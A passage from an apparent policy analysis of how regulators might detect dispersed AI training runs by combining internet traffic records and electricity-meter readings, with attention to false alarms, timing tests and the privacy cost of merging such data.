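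For training spread over homes and small offices, traffic therefore seems to be the better first signal. Even one consumer graphics card raises uploads far above normal, and the addresses in the traffic can lead to other nodes. Electricity use is better for finding jobs that hardly communicate, if the machines draw enough power to stand out. Inside a known data centre, a fast power meter has the advantage that inspectors can use their own and don't have to trust the operator's equipment.

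Traffic is not always more reliable evidence than electricity use. It is plausibly more reliable for detecting today's dispersed training, although nobody has measured the two detection rates at the same false-positive rate. For a key search, it is not more reliable, because traffic volume provides almost no evidence of the search.

### What the two signals add to each other

The simplest way to combine traffic and electricity evidence is to require both heavy uploads and high power use. This would rule out electric heating, which uses a lot of power but causes no uploads, and cloud backups, which use little power. Some false alarms would remain, because a small company that hosts websites or edits video might meet both conditions.

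Timing could remove more of them. With INTELLECT-1's method, a node's power falls while its traffic rises. Suppose 15-minute electricity readings show one drop in each 45-minute round. If the drop were unrelated to the transfer, the two would occur in the same reading about a third of the time, and the chance of that happening in ten independent rounds in a row would be about 1 in 59,000. A studio that repeatedly rendered a video and then uploaded it would also match, but it wouldn't download as much as it sent. The test would fail if the nodes kept computing during the exchange.

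Measurements from data centres give some support for combining signals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that used power, network bandwidth and readings from inside the servers to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The operators cooperated, and the result doesn't show how much each signal contributed. Ansari notes that power alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

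An investigator could also use traffic and electricity data in sequence. If a tip or an inspection has revealed one node, flow records can list the addresses it contacts. Electricity readings could then help separate sites that compute heavily from those that only store or forward data. This would require far fewer people's records than a nationwide search, and the base rate of nodes among those contacts would be much higher.

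If the nodes communicate only through cloud storage, as Covenant-72B's did, the storage company would have to identify the customers who download the same updates. Electricity readings might then show which of them run large machines.

An ISP and an electricity company don't normally share data, and they may list the same customer under different names. Frequent electricity readings are also private because they can show when people are at home or asleep. Combining them with traffic records would reveal more about a household than either does alone, so it would need at least as clear a legal basis as a search of flow records.
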